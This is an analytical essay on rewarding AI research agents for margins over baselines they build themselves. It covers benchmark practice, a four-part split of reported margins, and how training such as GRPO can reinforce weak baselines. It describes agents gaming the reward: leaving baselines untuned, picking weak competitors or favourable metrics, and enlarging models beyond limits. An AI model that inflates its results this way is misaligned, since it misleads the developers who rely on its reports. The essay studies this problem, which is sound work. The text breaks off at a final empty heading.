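# Rewarding a research agent for beating a baseline it builds itself

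## The reward and who controls each side of the comparison

A research agent is an AI system that carries out empirical research by itself, from proposing a method and writing the code to running the experiments and reporting the result. Today's agents run on large language models, and many study machine learning, where an experiment is a program and needs no laboratory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the abilities such a system needs, including searching the literature, forming hypotheses, writing training scripts "with proper controls", analysing the logs and retrying failed runs.

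*FML-bench* (2026) compares several strategies that agents use to search for an idea that works, and they differ a good deal. The AI Scientist v1 generates a batch of ideas and then tries them one at a time, so the outcome of one has no effect on the next. AIDE keeps a branching tree of programs and alternates between improving the best one and repairing broken ones. Autoresearch keeps a single current version and accepts a change only if it strictly improves the score on validation data (examples set aside for checking).

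In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have agents try to train a bad habit, such as deception or sycophancy, out of a small language model. Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its top choice as a short paper before it has any results. A second AI system checks the code. The agent then trains the model for about half an hour on one GPU, a separate program scores it, and the result goes to a forum that the other agents can read. The agent repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours.

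Each cycle ends in a number that the agent uses to decide which ideas to keep. Developers can also use such a number as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model this way to propose experiments. Running every proposal would take too many resources, so a second language model uses records of real experiments to predict each proposal's gain, and the reward is based on those predictions.

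The natural reward is the improvement margin, the amount by which the new method beats an existing one (the baseline). This reward becomes a problem when the same agent also supplies the baseline.

### Why machine learning reports progress as a comparison

An accuracy of 80% can be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, and researchers usually have no theory that predicts what a method should reach. So they compare the new method with an old one. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call this the field's "iron rule", a phrase they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Under this rule, a new algorithm is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. In their account, a benchmark consists of a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric (the formula that turns predictions into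 a score) and a public leaderboard.

They trace the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded much early AI work and seen grand promises fail. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework. Competitors got the same concrete problem and public training data and were scored on data they had not seen, so a research group controlled very little besides its own method.

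There is also an empirical reason to reward relative performance instead of raw scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) reports that models' accuracies do not carry over from one image dataset to another, even a similar one, but their ranking largely does. Hardt finds the rankings less stable on newer benchmarks that combine many language tasks.

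Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that even when the evaluation data are plentiful, independently drawn and untouched by training, the scores support conclusions only about that problem and only relative to the competitors in the comparison. The scores therefore don't support claims about methods that nobody ran.

### Baselines and hyperparameters

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control. It serves the same purpose as the untreated group in a drug trial. The text calls a baseline "strong" only if it was tuned with at least as much care and compute as the new method.

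Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers. Researchers can't calculate the best values in advance, so they try a batch of settings and keep the one that works best. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the compute they use to try them.

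The range of settings searched during tuning also matters. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, simulated tuning AdamW, a standard training algorithm, with 20 trials from each of two reasonable-looking ranges. The narrower range gave better validation results on all eight of their tasks. They conclude that the tuning procedure must count as part of the method, because a researcher can only compare one tuned instance with another. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, includes an item for reporting how researchers trained and optimised their baselines, because a weak baseline can make the new method's benefit misleading.

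This problem predates AI agents. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of gains that the original papers credited to new network designs but later work attributed to better hyperparameter tuning. It also cites a finding from information retrieval, the study of search engines, that many papers beat the same weak baselines but together produced little overall improvement.

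### Three forms of the margin

Write M for the new method's score and B for the baseline's, and let higher be better. The simplest margin is the difference:

margin = M − B

A method that scores 80 against a baseline's 76 has a margin of 4 points.

Where the goal is speed, researchers prefer a ratio. If the baseline needs time T_B to do a job and the new method needs T_M, then

speedup = T_B / T_M

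Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a margin of this kind. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. These figures can be compared because people fixed the goal and the measure of success beforehand and give every model the same test.

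Speedups can also be misleading if the baseline was trained for longer than it needed, as Dahl and colleagues show by comparing AdamW with itself. They trained the same image classifier with budgets of 233,333 and 186,666 steps. The median error rates were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference barely distinguishable from random variation. If the shorter run is labeled "new method" and the longer one "baseline", AdamW appears to be 1.25 times as fast as itself. Researchers can make this mistake in good faith, because those who want the lowest possible error tend to train for a generous number of steps, and a later paper can then treat that number as the time the old method needed.

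The last form is the fraction of a gap that the new method closes. It needs a third number, a ceiling C:

fraction closed = (M − B) / (C − B)

The best-known example is "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. The floor is the score of a small model trained on correct answers. That small model then labels fresh examples, mistakes included, and a large model trains on those labels; its score is the "weak-to-strong" performance. The ceiling is the score of the large model when it trains on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula out:

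PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

For example, if the weak model scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, use PGR to score Anthropic's automated researchers. Chen and colleagues use a similar measure, where B is the untrained model's score and C is a perfect score on the benchmark. They combine several benchmarks by geometric mean, so a method gets zero overall if even one benchmark shows no improvement.

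B has a slightly different meaning in these fractions. It is a floor, the performance of the untrained model or the weak teacher before any method is applied, so it is hard to dispute. But closing 60% of the gap above a floor does not show that the new method is better than others, some of which might close 70%. To compare them, someone has to choose the other methods, tune them and compute their fractions too, which brings back the problem of who controls the comparison.

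### The decisions behind one comparison

A single reported margin rests on at least these choices:

- which competitor serves as the baseline
- whose code runs it: the original authors' release, or a fresh implementation
- how much tuning it gets, and over what range of settings
- which datasets appear in the comparison
- which metric turns the outputs into scores
- which runs count, given that training involves chance and two runs of the same program rarely score the same

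*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives its readers a shorter version of much the same list of warnings. Whoever reports an improvement usually picks the competitors and re-scores them personally, and can also pick which benchmarks to show.

Most published set-ups for research agents leave several of these choices to people. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), people supply a baseline codebase, and an automated executor patches the agent's idea into a sandboxed copy, runs it and returns the benchmark result. One of its tasks is to train a small language model, with training time fixed at 25 minutes and the score defined as one divided by the validation loss. The agent can change M but not B. *FML-bench* also measures agents against a supplied, unmodified baseline. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) scores agents against human records for training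 a small language model quickly. The researchers re-ran every human record on the same hardware the agents used, so neither side gained from a faster machine.

Agents are already starting to make some of these choices. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) tests whether agents can build the evaluation itself, by selecting existing tasks, writing new ones or mixing the two. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the agent is given only a question and must deliver a complete research report, so it designs the whole experiment, including the controls.

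When the agent holds every decision on the list, it controls B as much as M. It writes both programs, decides how long to tune each, chooses the datasets and reports the difference. It can get a flattering result without falsifying anything. Human researchers are in a similar position. Dahl and colleagues write that people who propose new training algorithms have a conflict of interest because they have "total control over the baselines" they compare against. Even in good faith, they add, it is very easy to handicap a baseline by accident, for instance by choosing a learning-rate schedule that happens to suit the new method. Human researchers also have to consider their reputation, reviewers and the prospect of a rival re-running the experiment. An agent trained only on the margin lacks these restraints, which creates the conditions for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking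 its goal once someone optimises it.

### Splitting the margin into four parts

It helps to have exact names for the places a margin can come from. Suppose there is an agreed full set of tasks for the problem, and call the known method that scores best on it, after proper tuning, the strongest competitor. Then

reported margin = true advantage + omission gap + tuning gap + selection gap

The reward is meant to reflect the true advantage, which is the new method's score minus the strongest competitor's, with both properly tuned, on the full set of tasks. The omission gap is the strongest competitor's score minus that of the competitor the agent chose, again with both properly tuned. The tuning gap is the chosen competitor's properly tuned score minus its score as the agent ran it, including any loss from a clumsy re-implementation. The selection gap is the increase in the margin when the agent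 reports only some datasets or metrics, or only lucky runs.

Here is an invented example. On the full set of tasks, the agent's new method scores 80.

| Quantity (invented numbers) | Score | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest competitor, tuned | 81 | true advantage: 80 − 81 = −1 |
| Chosen competitor, tuned | 79 | omission gap: 81 − 79 = +2 |
| Chosen competitor, as actually run | 76 | tuning gap: 79 − 76 = +3 |
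| Margin on the full set of tasks | 4 | |
| Margin on the reported datasets | 6 | selection gap: 6 − 4 = +2 |

The agent's reward is therefore −1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = +6, although its method is worse than the best one already known and would have received −1 in an honest comparison.

The identity holds for any numbers because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. It doesn't reveal the agent's motive, since a careless agent and a scheming one can produce the same four figures. The omission gap and the tuning gap cannot be negative, given what "strongest" and "properly tuned" mean, but the selection gap can be negative if the agent happens to report the datasets on which its method does worst. The formula also assumes that the agent has tuned its own method well, which is a fair assumption when its reward depends on doing so.

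For speedups, the same split works on logarithms, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. For fractions, the four parts don't simply add, because a lower B increases both the numerator M − B and the denominator C − B.

The split is hard to use in practice because the agent's report contains only the 6 and the scores it came from. To recover the −1, someone has to know that the competitor scoring 81 exists, tune the one that scored 76, and run everything on the datasets the agent left out.

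## The case for letting the agent run its own baseline

There are good reasons to consider letting the agent run its own baseline. A margin over a baseline is easier to compare across problems than a raw score. A new question may have no baseline until whoever asks it builds one. And a comparison is most precise when both methods run under the same conditions, which is easy to arrange when one party runs both. Few researchers, if any, have defended agent-run baselines outright, so this section builds the case from what developers of research agents and benchmarks already do and the reasons they give.

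### Why reward a margin

If a developer trained one agent on many research problems and rewarded raw scores, the reward would depend mostly on how easy each problem happened to be. Rewarding the margin over the baseline corrects for this, because the baseline is run on the same problem.

The problem is worse when the units differ. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, gave agents ten research codebases and asked them to improve the training algorithm in each. The ten final metrics include a solve rate, an aesthetic score for generated images and an error measure for language models, and an average of those would mean nothing. So the benchmark puts every task on one scale, where 0 is a model with no information about the task, 0.1 is the codebase's original algorithm and 1 is the best possible result. For a method that beats the baseline,

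score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (M − B) / (C − B)

This is the fraction of a gap closed, except that B is now a working competitor and C is the metric's optimum. Chi and colleagues wanted a graded score partly because developers might use the benchmark for reinforcement learning. With a pass-or-fail reward, a near miss and a very poor result both score zero, so an agent that rarely beats the baseline learns little from most of its attempts.

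The choice of scale still matters. One task measures perplexity, an error measure on which 1 is perfect. Cutting it from 53.4 to 16.2 closes 71% of the distance to perfection in raw units. But perplexity is an exponential, and on the logarithmic scale that Chi and colleagues use, the same cut closes 30%. *FML-bench* instead divides the improvement by the metric's full theoretical range, so a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as 0.05, although it closes half of the remaining gap. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) also converts each task's metric to a common reward scale before averaging gains.

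There is some evidence that a margin works as a training reward. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, the gain is a reference configuration's loss (its prediction error) minus the loss after the proposed change. The researchers divide each predicted gain by a task-specific scale, so that the tasks with the largest gains don't dominate training, and cap extreme values. They tested the trained model's proposals with real runs on new tasks. On the main family of language models, the average proposal raised the loss by 7.94 thousandths of a bit per byte before training and lowered it by 17.06 afterwards. Proposals from the much stronger GPT-6-sol lowered it by 6.51. However, the task fixed the reference configuration, so this result doesn't test what happens when the agent runs the baseline.

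### Questions that have no ready baseline

A baseline can be supplied only if someone has already worked on the problem. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished research directions from ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, and asked agents to write the follow-up papers. Some directions have obvious competitors. One, for example, is to reconstruct a function faster than two existing methods do. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For these, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question, including what to compare with, before it runs anything.

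This is a real argument for letting agents build their own controls, but a limited one. The exploratory questions have no single metric to optimise, so there is no obvious margin to reward. In the work by Lee and colleagues, the scientists, not the agents, set the standard by writing down in advance what a successful paper must establish, and the agents received the original paper's code and data.

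The argument applies better to tasks that have an agreed metric but no existing method. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tests agents on 15 medical tasks. One agent uses the Autoresearch strategy, but here it has to build the initial model itself, and that model becomes the baseline for its second.

### Running both methods under the same conditions

A baseline score copied from a published paper may come from a different version of the test, a faster machine or a longer training run. Chi and colleagues avoid this by running the original algorithm again. Their agents get four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code and can check their progress on a stand-in metric that takes little compute. The organisers then run the rewritten code from a clean start for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agents never see. The original code goes through the same procedure with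 the same hardware, time limit, evaluator and data, so only the source code differs.

Chi and colleagues call re-running the original code the strictest comparison available. They write that their baseline is "not a published number", so nobody can have tuned it on a different evaluation. It was also hard to beat, with 124 of 290 attempts scoring below it. But the benchmark's designers run this baseline, not the agent, so the argument supports re-running a baseline whether or not the agent is the one to do it.

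Matched runs also reduce random error. For any two scores,

Var(M − B) = Var(M) + Var(B) − 2Cov(M, B)

Var is the variance, which measures how much a score changes from run to run, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. If the runs have nothing in common, the covariance is zero and the two variances add up. If both methods face the same hard questions or the same unlucky order of training data, much of the effect is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

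Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the runs are independent, the variance of the margin is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a true advantage of 1 point is hard to distinguish from noise. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so the same advantage is more than twice the standard deviation. Independent runs would need ten times as many repetitions to match that precision.

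Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the effect with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference between the students if both took the same exam. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction from problem-by-problem comparison "free", since it needs no extra runs.

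The two sides of a comparison can share random seeds as well as questions. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so a program run twice with the same seed makes the same "random" choices both times. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies with and without a basic income in an economic simulation, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma treated the same runs as independent, the interval widened to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

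That result comes from one simulator, and Sharma notes that pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero and hurts when it is negative. The results of two different training algorithms may well be less correlated than those of two versions of one simulation. If one algorithm draws an extra random number early on, everything random after that can differ even with the same seed.

An agent that has the code for both the baseline and its own method can run them on the same data, seeds and hardware with little extra effort, whereas a baseline score copied from a paper usually comes from a different setup. A third party who runs both programs gets the same benefit.

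### Systems that already come close

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest existing example. The first version of the system needed a person to write a code template for every new topic, and that template served as the baseline. The second version removes the template. It writes a working prototype of its own idea, then tunes settings such as the learning rate to create what the paper calls a "robust experimental baseline". This stage ends when training has stabilised and the code runs on at least two datasets. The system then carries out its main research plan on top of the tuned prototype, followed by ablations, which remove or change one component at a time. It repeats the best experiments with different seeds and reports averages and standard deviations.

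Tuning the baseline before developing the new method is good practice, and the system can report failure. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The one that scored above the average acceptance threshold reported that its proposed training penalty gave no significant improvement. However, the system was not trained with a reward for its margin over the baseline. A language model chooses which experiments to continue by looking at performance, training curves and plots. The tuned baseline is also the system's own prototype, which may be much weaker than the strongest competing method.

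*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from a human's research idea and leaves most of the rest to a team of agents. Agents playing a PhD student and a postdoc agree on which models and datasets to use, and another agent writes the experiment code from an empty file. A language model scores each program from 0 to 1 on how well the code and its output follow the plan, so here too a larger margin over the baseline doesn't directly raise the score. Other researchers have since tested both systems for biased choices of benchmark and metric.

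Jr. AI Scientist does try to beat a baseline, but people choose that baseline. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, give the system one published paper and its code as the baseline. The system proposes an idea, gets a first version running, and then makes up to 50 attempts to beat the baseline. In each attempt, a coding agent modifies either the first version or the best one so far, and the system runs the result. As soon as a bug-free version beats the baseline, the system moves on to ablations and writes the paper. Miyai and colleagues tried about ten ideas for each one that succeeded.

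A loop that stops at the first success will sometimes stop at a lucky run. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successes may be due to chance and may not carry over to other datasets.

They also saw false gains that were not due to luck. One task was to tell images of familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. The standard test code feeds the two kinds in separate batches, and the agent's method normalised its scores within each batch, so the results depended on which kind the batch contained. They write that an expert would spot this immediately, but the agent often arrived at such solutions even when it was given a baseline.

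In 2025, Miyai and colleagues considered letting the agent select and reproduce the baseline but decided this was premature, because agents were still poor at reproducing published work. They therefore compared only with the supplied baseline, and they agreed with reviewers that this was not enough. Their objection was about competence, so it weakens as agents improve, and agents have become much better programmers since then.

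### What execution-grounded training rewarded

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an idea generator on the results of real experiments. As in *Continually self-improving AI*, people supplied the baseline code, an automated executor ran each idea, and the reward on the first task, training a small language model, was one divided by the validation loss. On the second task, teaching a small model mathematics, the reward was the model's validation accuracy. Failed runs got a reward of zero.

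The researchers did not subtract the baseline's score from the rewards, and with a fixed baseline, doing so would have made no difference. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each idea's reward with the average reward for a group of ideas on the same task. Subtracting the baseline's 48% accuracy from every reward lowers the average by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same. If the agent ran its own baseline on each attempt, the baseline's score would vary, and subtracting it would affect which attempts the training reinforces.

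Average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. On the language-model task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the generator's 128 proposals at the start and 119 near the end.

Si and colleagues had more success with evolutionary search, which prompts the model for variations on earlier ideas that beat the baseline, without changing its weights. This raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On the other task, it cut training time from the supplied baseline's 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes. That is 1.8 times as fast, but still takes about nine times as long as the best human solution, which took 2.1 minutes.

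### The assumption of comparable effort

This argument assumes that the baseline gets about as much effort as the new method. Sharing seeds and data makes the estimate of the margin more precise, but it doesn't correct for a weak baseline. In Sharma's comparison, the paired and independent estimates were identical, and only the uncertainty changed. If an agent's baseline scores 3 points below the best it could reach, the measured margin will be 3 points too large, and pairing will only measure that inflated margin more precisely.

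Identical conditions don't guarantee equal effort either. In the benchmark by Chi and colleagues, the original algorithms get the same twelve-hour limit as the agents' versions, but nobody spends four hours improving them first. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like training length and hyperparameters. Those 141 averaged 0.126, slightly above the baseline's 0.1. In the mathematics task of Si and colleagues, the winning search tried 500 ideas, 41% of them hyperparameter changes, while the baseline kept its supplied settings. The 69.4% came from a simplified and precisely tuned version of the original algorithm. Some of the 21-point margin may come from tuning that would have helped the original too.

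In both cases people had fixed the baseline beforehand, so the agent could not weaken it. An agent that runs its own baseline decides how hard to tune it. Unless someone imposes an equal tuning budget for the baseline and the agent's method, a fair comparison requires the agent to spend compute on strengthening the baseline, which lowers its own reward.

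## The case against: lowering the baseline pays as well as improving the method

Lowering the baseline's score by a point raises the margin as much as improving the method's score by a point, and it is usually easier. The case against agent-run baselines rests on this and does not depend on the agent wanting to cheat.

### Maximising the margin means minimising the baseline

Suppose the agent can pick its method from everything it is able to build, and its baseline from every version of every existing method it is able to run. If neither choice limits the other, then

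max (M − B) = max M − min B

An agent rewarded for its margin over a baseline it builds itself can raise that margin by improving its method or by weakening the baseline. The developer wants a better method, and weakening the baseline does nothing to improve it. Suppose the agent's method scores 80 at best, and an existing method scores 68, 72, 76 or 79 depending on its settings. A careful researcher compares with the 79 and reports a margin of 1. The agent gets the highest reward by comparing with the 68 and reporting a margin of 12, and 11 of those points come from choosing worse settings for the baseline.

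A better method still earns more, so the agent still has a reason to improve it. But the reward no longer ranks attempts correctly. An attempt whose method scores 80 against a reported baseline of 79 earns 1 point, while one whose method scores only 75 against a reported baseline of 68 earns 7.

Compute is limited in practice, so tuning the baseline competes with tuning the method. Each GPU-hour spent on the baseline tends to raise B and can't be used to raise M. The agent maximises its reward by spending its whole tuning budget on the method.

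Forcing both methods to use the same settings doesn't solve this if the agent picks the settings. It then gets the most reward by choosing the shared setting s with the largest margin M(s) − B(s), where M is the new method's score and B is the baseline's. Suppose the new method scores 80 and the baseline 79 at one learning rate, and they score 70 and 55 at another. The margin is 1 at the first learning rate and 15 at the second, so the agent gets more reward for reporting the second, where its own method scores ten points lower.

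How much a weak baseline raises the reward depends on how the margin is defined. In this invented example, the new method always scores 80 and the ceiling C is 100.

| Baseline score B | Difference M − B | Ratio M / B | Fraction closed (M − B) / (C − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 40 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 72 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 79.2 | 100 | 0.80 |

If scores can't go below zero, the difference is at most 80 and the fraction at most 0.8, but the ratio grows without limit as B approaches zero. A speedup also has no limit, because T_B is the numerator and a program can always run more slowly.

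### Where a point of margin is cheapest

An agent under pressure to raise its margin should, in theory, do whatever gains the next point with the least effort. Neglecting the baseline lowers B and also saves compute, because the agent skips the tuning. The incentive to do this therefore depends largely on how hard it is to raise M honestly. Benchmarks in which people supply the baseline and the agent can't weaken it provide decent evidence of how hard that is.

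*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. It kept each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines, removed the new method, and asked an agent to invent one that beat the strongest baseline. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs.

That one win was on a task about explaining a model's predictions on time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one metric, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the original paper's method. On the other metric, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The win counts under the benchmark's rule, which combines the two metrics, but an agent free to choose its metrics could have reported only the first.

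More resources didn't help much. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. They also told the agent the main idea of the missing method. On a task where a model has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones, the agent then reached 78.5% accuracy, still short of the baseline's 86.75%. An agent that struggles to implement a known good idea would probably also struggle to rebuild somebody else's method. Its baseline could then be weak simply because the agent implemented it badly, and a margin reward would be higher as a result.

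*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. Each task has at least three human-designed methods, which the researchers reproduced, and the agent can edit only the component under study. On any one metric, the weakest human method gets 0 and the best usually gets 50. The best human methods average 42.6, partly because different methods win on different metrics. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, although it had the code of the human methods. It did beat them in robotics and optimisation.

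The same experiments include a small example of agents doing something easier than improving the method. A bigger model often scores higher whatever the method, so the benchmark normally rejects submissions above a size limit. When Lyu and colleagues removed the limit on some tasks, average scores didn't consistently rise, but agents sometimes enlarged their models, and some oversized submissions beat the best human result.

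Newer models do better. *Kimi K3*, which describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 49.9 on a 30-task subset of the benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 48.3 and the older GPT-5.5 scored 35.5. The best agents may have caught up with the supplied baselines, but the comparison is rough because the human average of 42.6 is for the full set.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most optimistic results in *Automating ML for Science*. They took 20 published benchmarks from fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy, reproduced the best published model on each, and gave four agents 12 hours and eight powerful GPUs to improve it. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published best, though this is a generous standard with four agents trying. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the baseline by 10.4% on average but fell short of it on two benchmarks.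 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged a 4.4% improvement and fell short on four.

These gains are legitimate, but few come from new methods. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of change for all three agents whose runs the researchers analysed. On a task of finding cone-shaped landforms in images of Mars, Opus raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the published model's object detector with an older, well-known one. In the four-part split, much of that gain is an omission gap, because a stronger competitor was already known before the agent started.

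If honest gains are getting easier, an agent has less reason to weaken the baseline. But Zhong and colleagues also show that a few hours of tuning can add several per cent to a respectable published model, so an agent can weaken its baseline by a similar amount just by leaving it untuned, which takes no time. This second effect probably matters more, because it is still hard to beat a competitor that has had the same tuning.

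### Training favours weak baselines without any intent

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, and all eight produce methods exactly as good as the strongest competitor. In six attempts it tunes the baseline properly, and the margin is 0. In the other two it runs short of time or keeps a software library's default settings, so the baseline comes out 3 points too low and each attempt scores 3.

GRPO, the training algorithm that Si and colleagues used, compares each reward with the group's average, which here is (2 × 3 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 0.75. The two careless attempts score 2.25 above the average, so training makes their behaviour more likely. The six careful attempts score 0.75 below it, so training makes careful tuning less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the agent knowing that a weak baseline raises its reward.

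The usual version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 1.3 here, which gives +1.7 and −0.6. If the careless attempts had gained only 0.3 points, the standard deviation would be ten times smaller and the results would be the same. In a real group, the methods differ in quality, and those differences would hide a gain of 0.3. Over many groups, however, differences unrelated to tuning tend to average out, while the bonus for skipping tuning is always in the same direction.

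More generally, if a fraction p of the attempts skip tuning the baseline, they score 3(1 − p) above the average and the others score 3p below it. The pressure to skip the tuning lasts until p reaches 1. By then the average reward has risen from 0.75 to 3. On a chart, this looks as if the agent has learned to do better research, but its methods are no better than at the start.

However, once every attempt has the same 3-point bonus, the bonus cancels out when each attempt is compared with the group average, and the reward again ranks attempts by the quality of their methods. Inflating every margin by the same amount therefore does little harm to training, although the reported margins are still wrong.

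The inflation is unlikely to stay constant. Once the agent has stopped tuning its baselines, some attempts will happen to use a weaker competitor, or a dataset on which the competitor does badly, and training will reinforce those choices too. The problem can also arise without changing the model's weights, because a search that keeps the attempts with the largest margins and generates variations on them also keeps whatever made their baselines weak.

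### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The margin in these examples is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. They describe each in terms of a "regulator", who chooses the proxy, and sometimes an agent, who responds to it.

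- In the regressional variant, choosing the highest proxy value also selects for error in the proxy. The attempt with the largest margin out of a hundred probably has a good method, but probably also a weak baseline or a lucky run.
- In the extremal variant, very high proxy values occur under unusual conditions where the normal relationship no longer holds. A margin of 2 points may well mean a better method, while a margin of 40 may mean that the baseline's training run collapsed.
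- In the causal variant, the regulator changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, or that breaks the connection between them. One of their examples is a teacher who changes the students' grades, which teaches the students nothing.
- In the adversarial variant, an agent with different goals responds to the regulator's choice of proxy. It can do so by producing any of the other three effects.

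Skipping the baseline's tuning works like the causal variant, because it raises the margin without changing the method. But it belongs under the adversarial variant, because the agent does it, not the developer who chose the reward. A badly chosen incentive is enough to produce this variant, even without hostility. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type a cobra effect, after a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, that people in colonial India began to breed cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones.

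In one model of the cobra effect, the agent changes some cause of the metric that the regulator either didn't observe or assumed was constant. The effort put into the baseline fits this description well. A developer may reward the margin over the baseline because large margins in careful studies usually came from good methods. That relationship held because somebody had tuned the baselines, and under the new reward the agent decides whether to tune them.

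### How much of a surprising margin is real

The regressional variant is the mildest, and it has a simple formula. Let A be the true advantage and D the sum of the omission, tuning and selection gaps, so the reported margin is R = A + D. Suppose A and D vary independently between attempts and are normally distributed, with means μA and μD and standard deviations σA and σD.

For normal variables, the best estimate of A given R is a straight line, with slope Cov(A, R) / Var(R). Because A and D are independent, Cov(A, R) is just σA², and Var(R) is σA² + σD². This gives

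expected A = μA + (R − μA − μD) × σA² / (σA² + σD²)

The bracket is the surprise, which is how far the reported margin exceeds the average one. The fraction after it is the share of the surprise that comes from a true advantage. If σA = 1 and σD = 3, the share is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the true advantage averages 0 points, the gap averages 4, and an attempt has a reported margin of 14. The surprise is 10 points, so the method is probably about 1 point better than the strongest competitor, and the gap accounts for the other 13.

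If both standard deviations are 1, the real share is 50%, and if σD is a third of σA, it is 90%. So the real share depends heavily on how much the gaps vary in practice. The normal curve is only an approximation, because the omission and tuning gaps can't be negative.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same formula for reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used one large reward model as the true goal and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against the smaller ones, the true score first rose and then fell. They point out that if the formula described the only effect, the true score would always rise with the reward, though by less than the reward indicated.

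Independence between A and D is one assumption that can fail. Let ρ be the correlation between them. The real share becomes

(σA² + ρσAσD) / (σA² + σD² + 2ρσAσD)

With σA = 1 and σD = 3 as before, a correlation of −0.5 makes the real share −0.5 / 7, or about −7%, so larger margins predict slightly worse methods. This could happen if agents with poor methods put more effort into finding weak baselines. The correlation could also be positive, since skipping the baseline's tuning frees compute for the method. At +0.5 the real share is about 19%, which is higher than the 10% at zero correlation but still low.

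### When a few baselines fail completely

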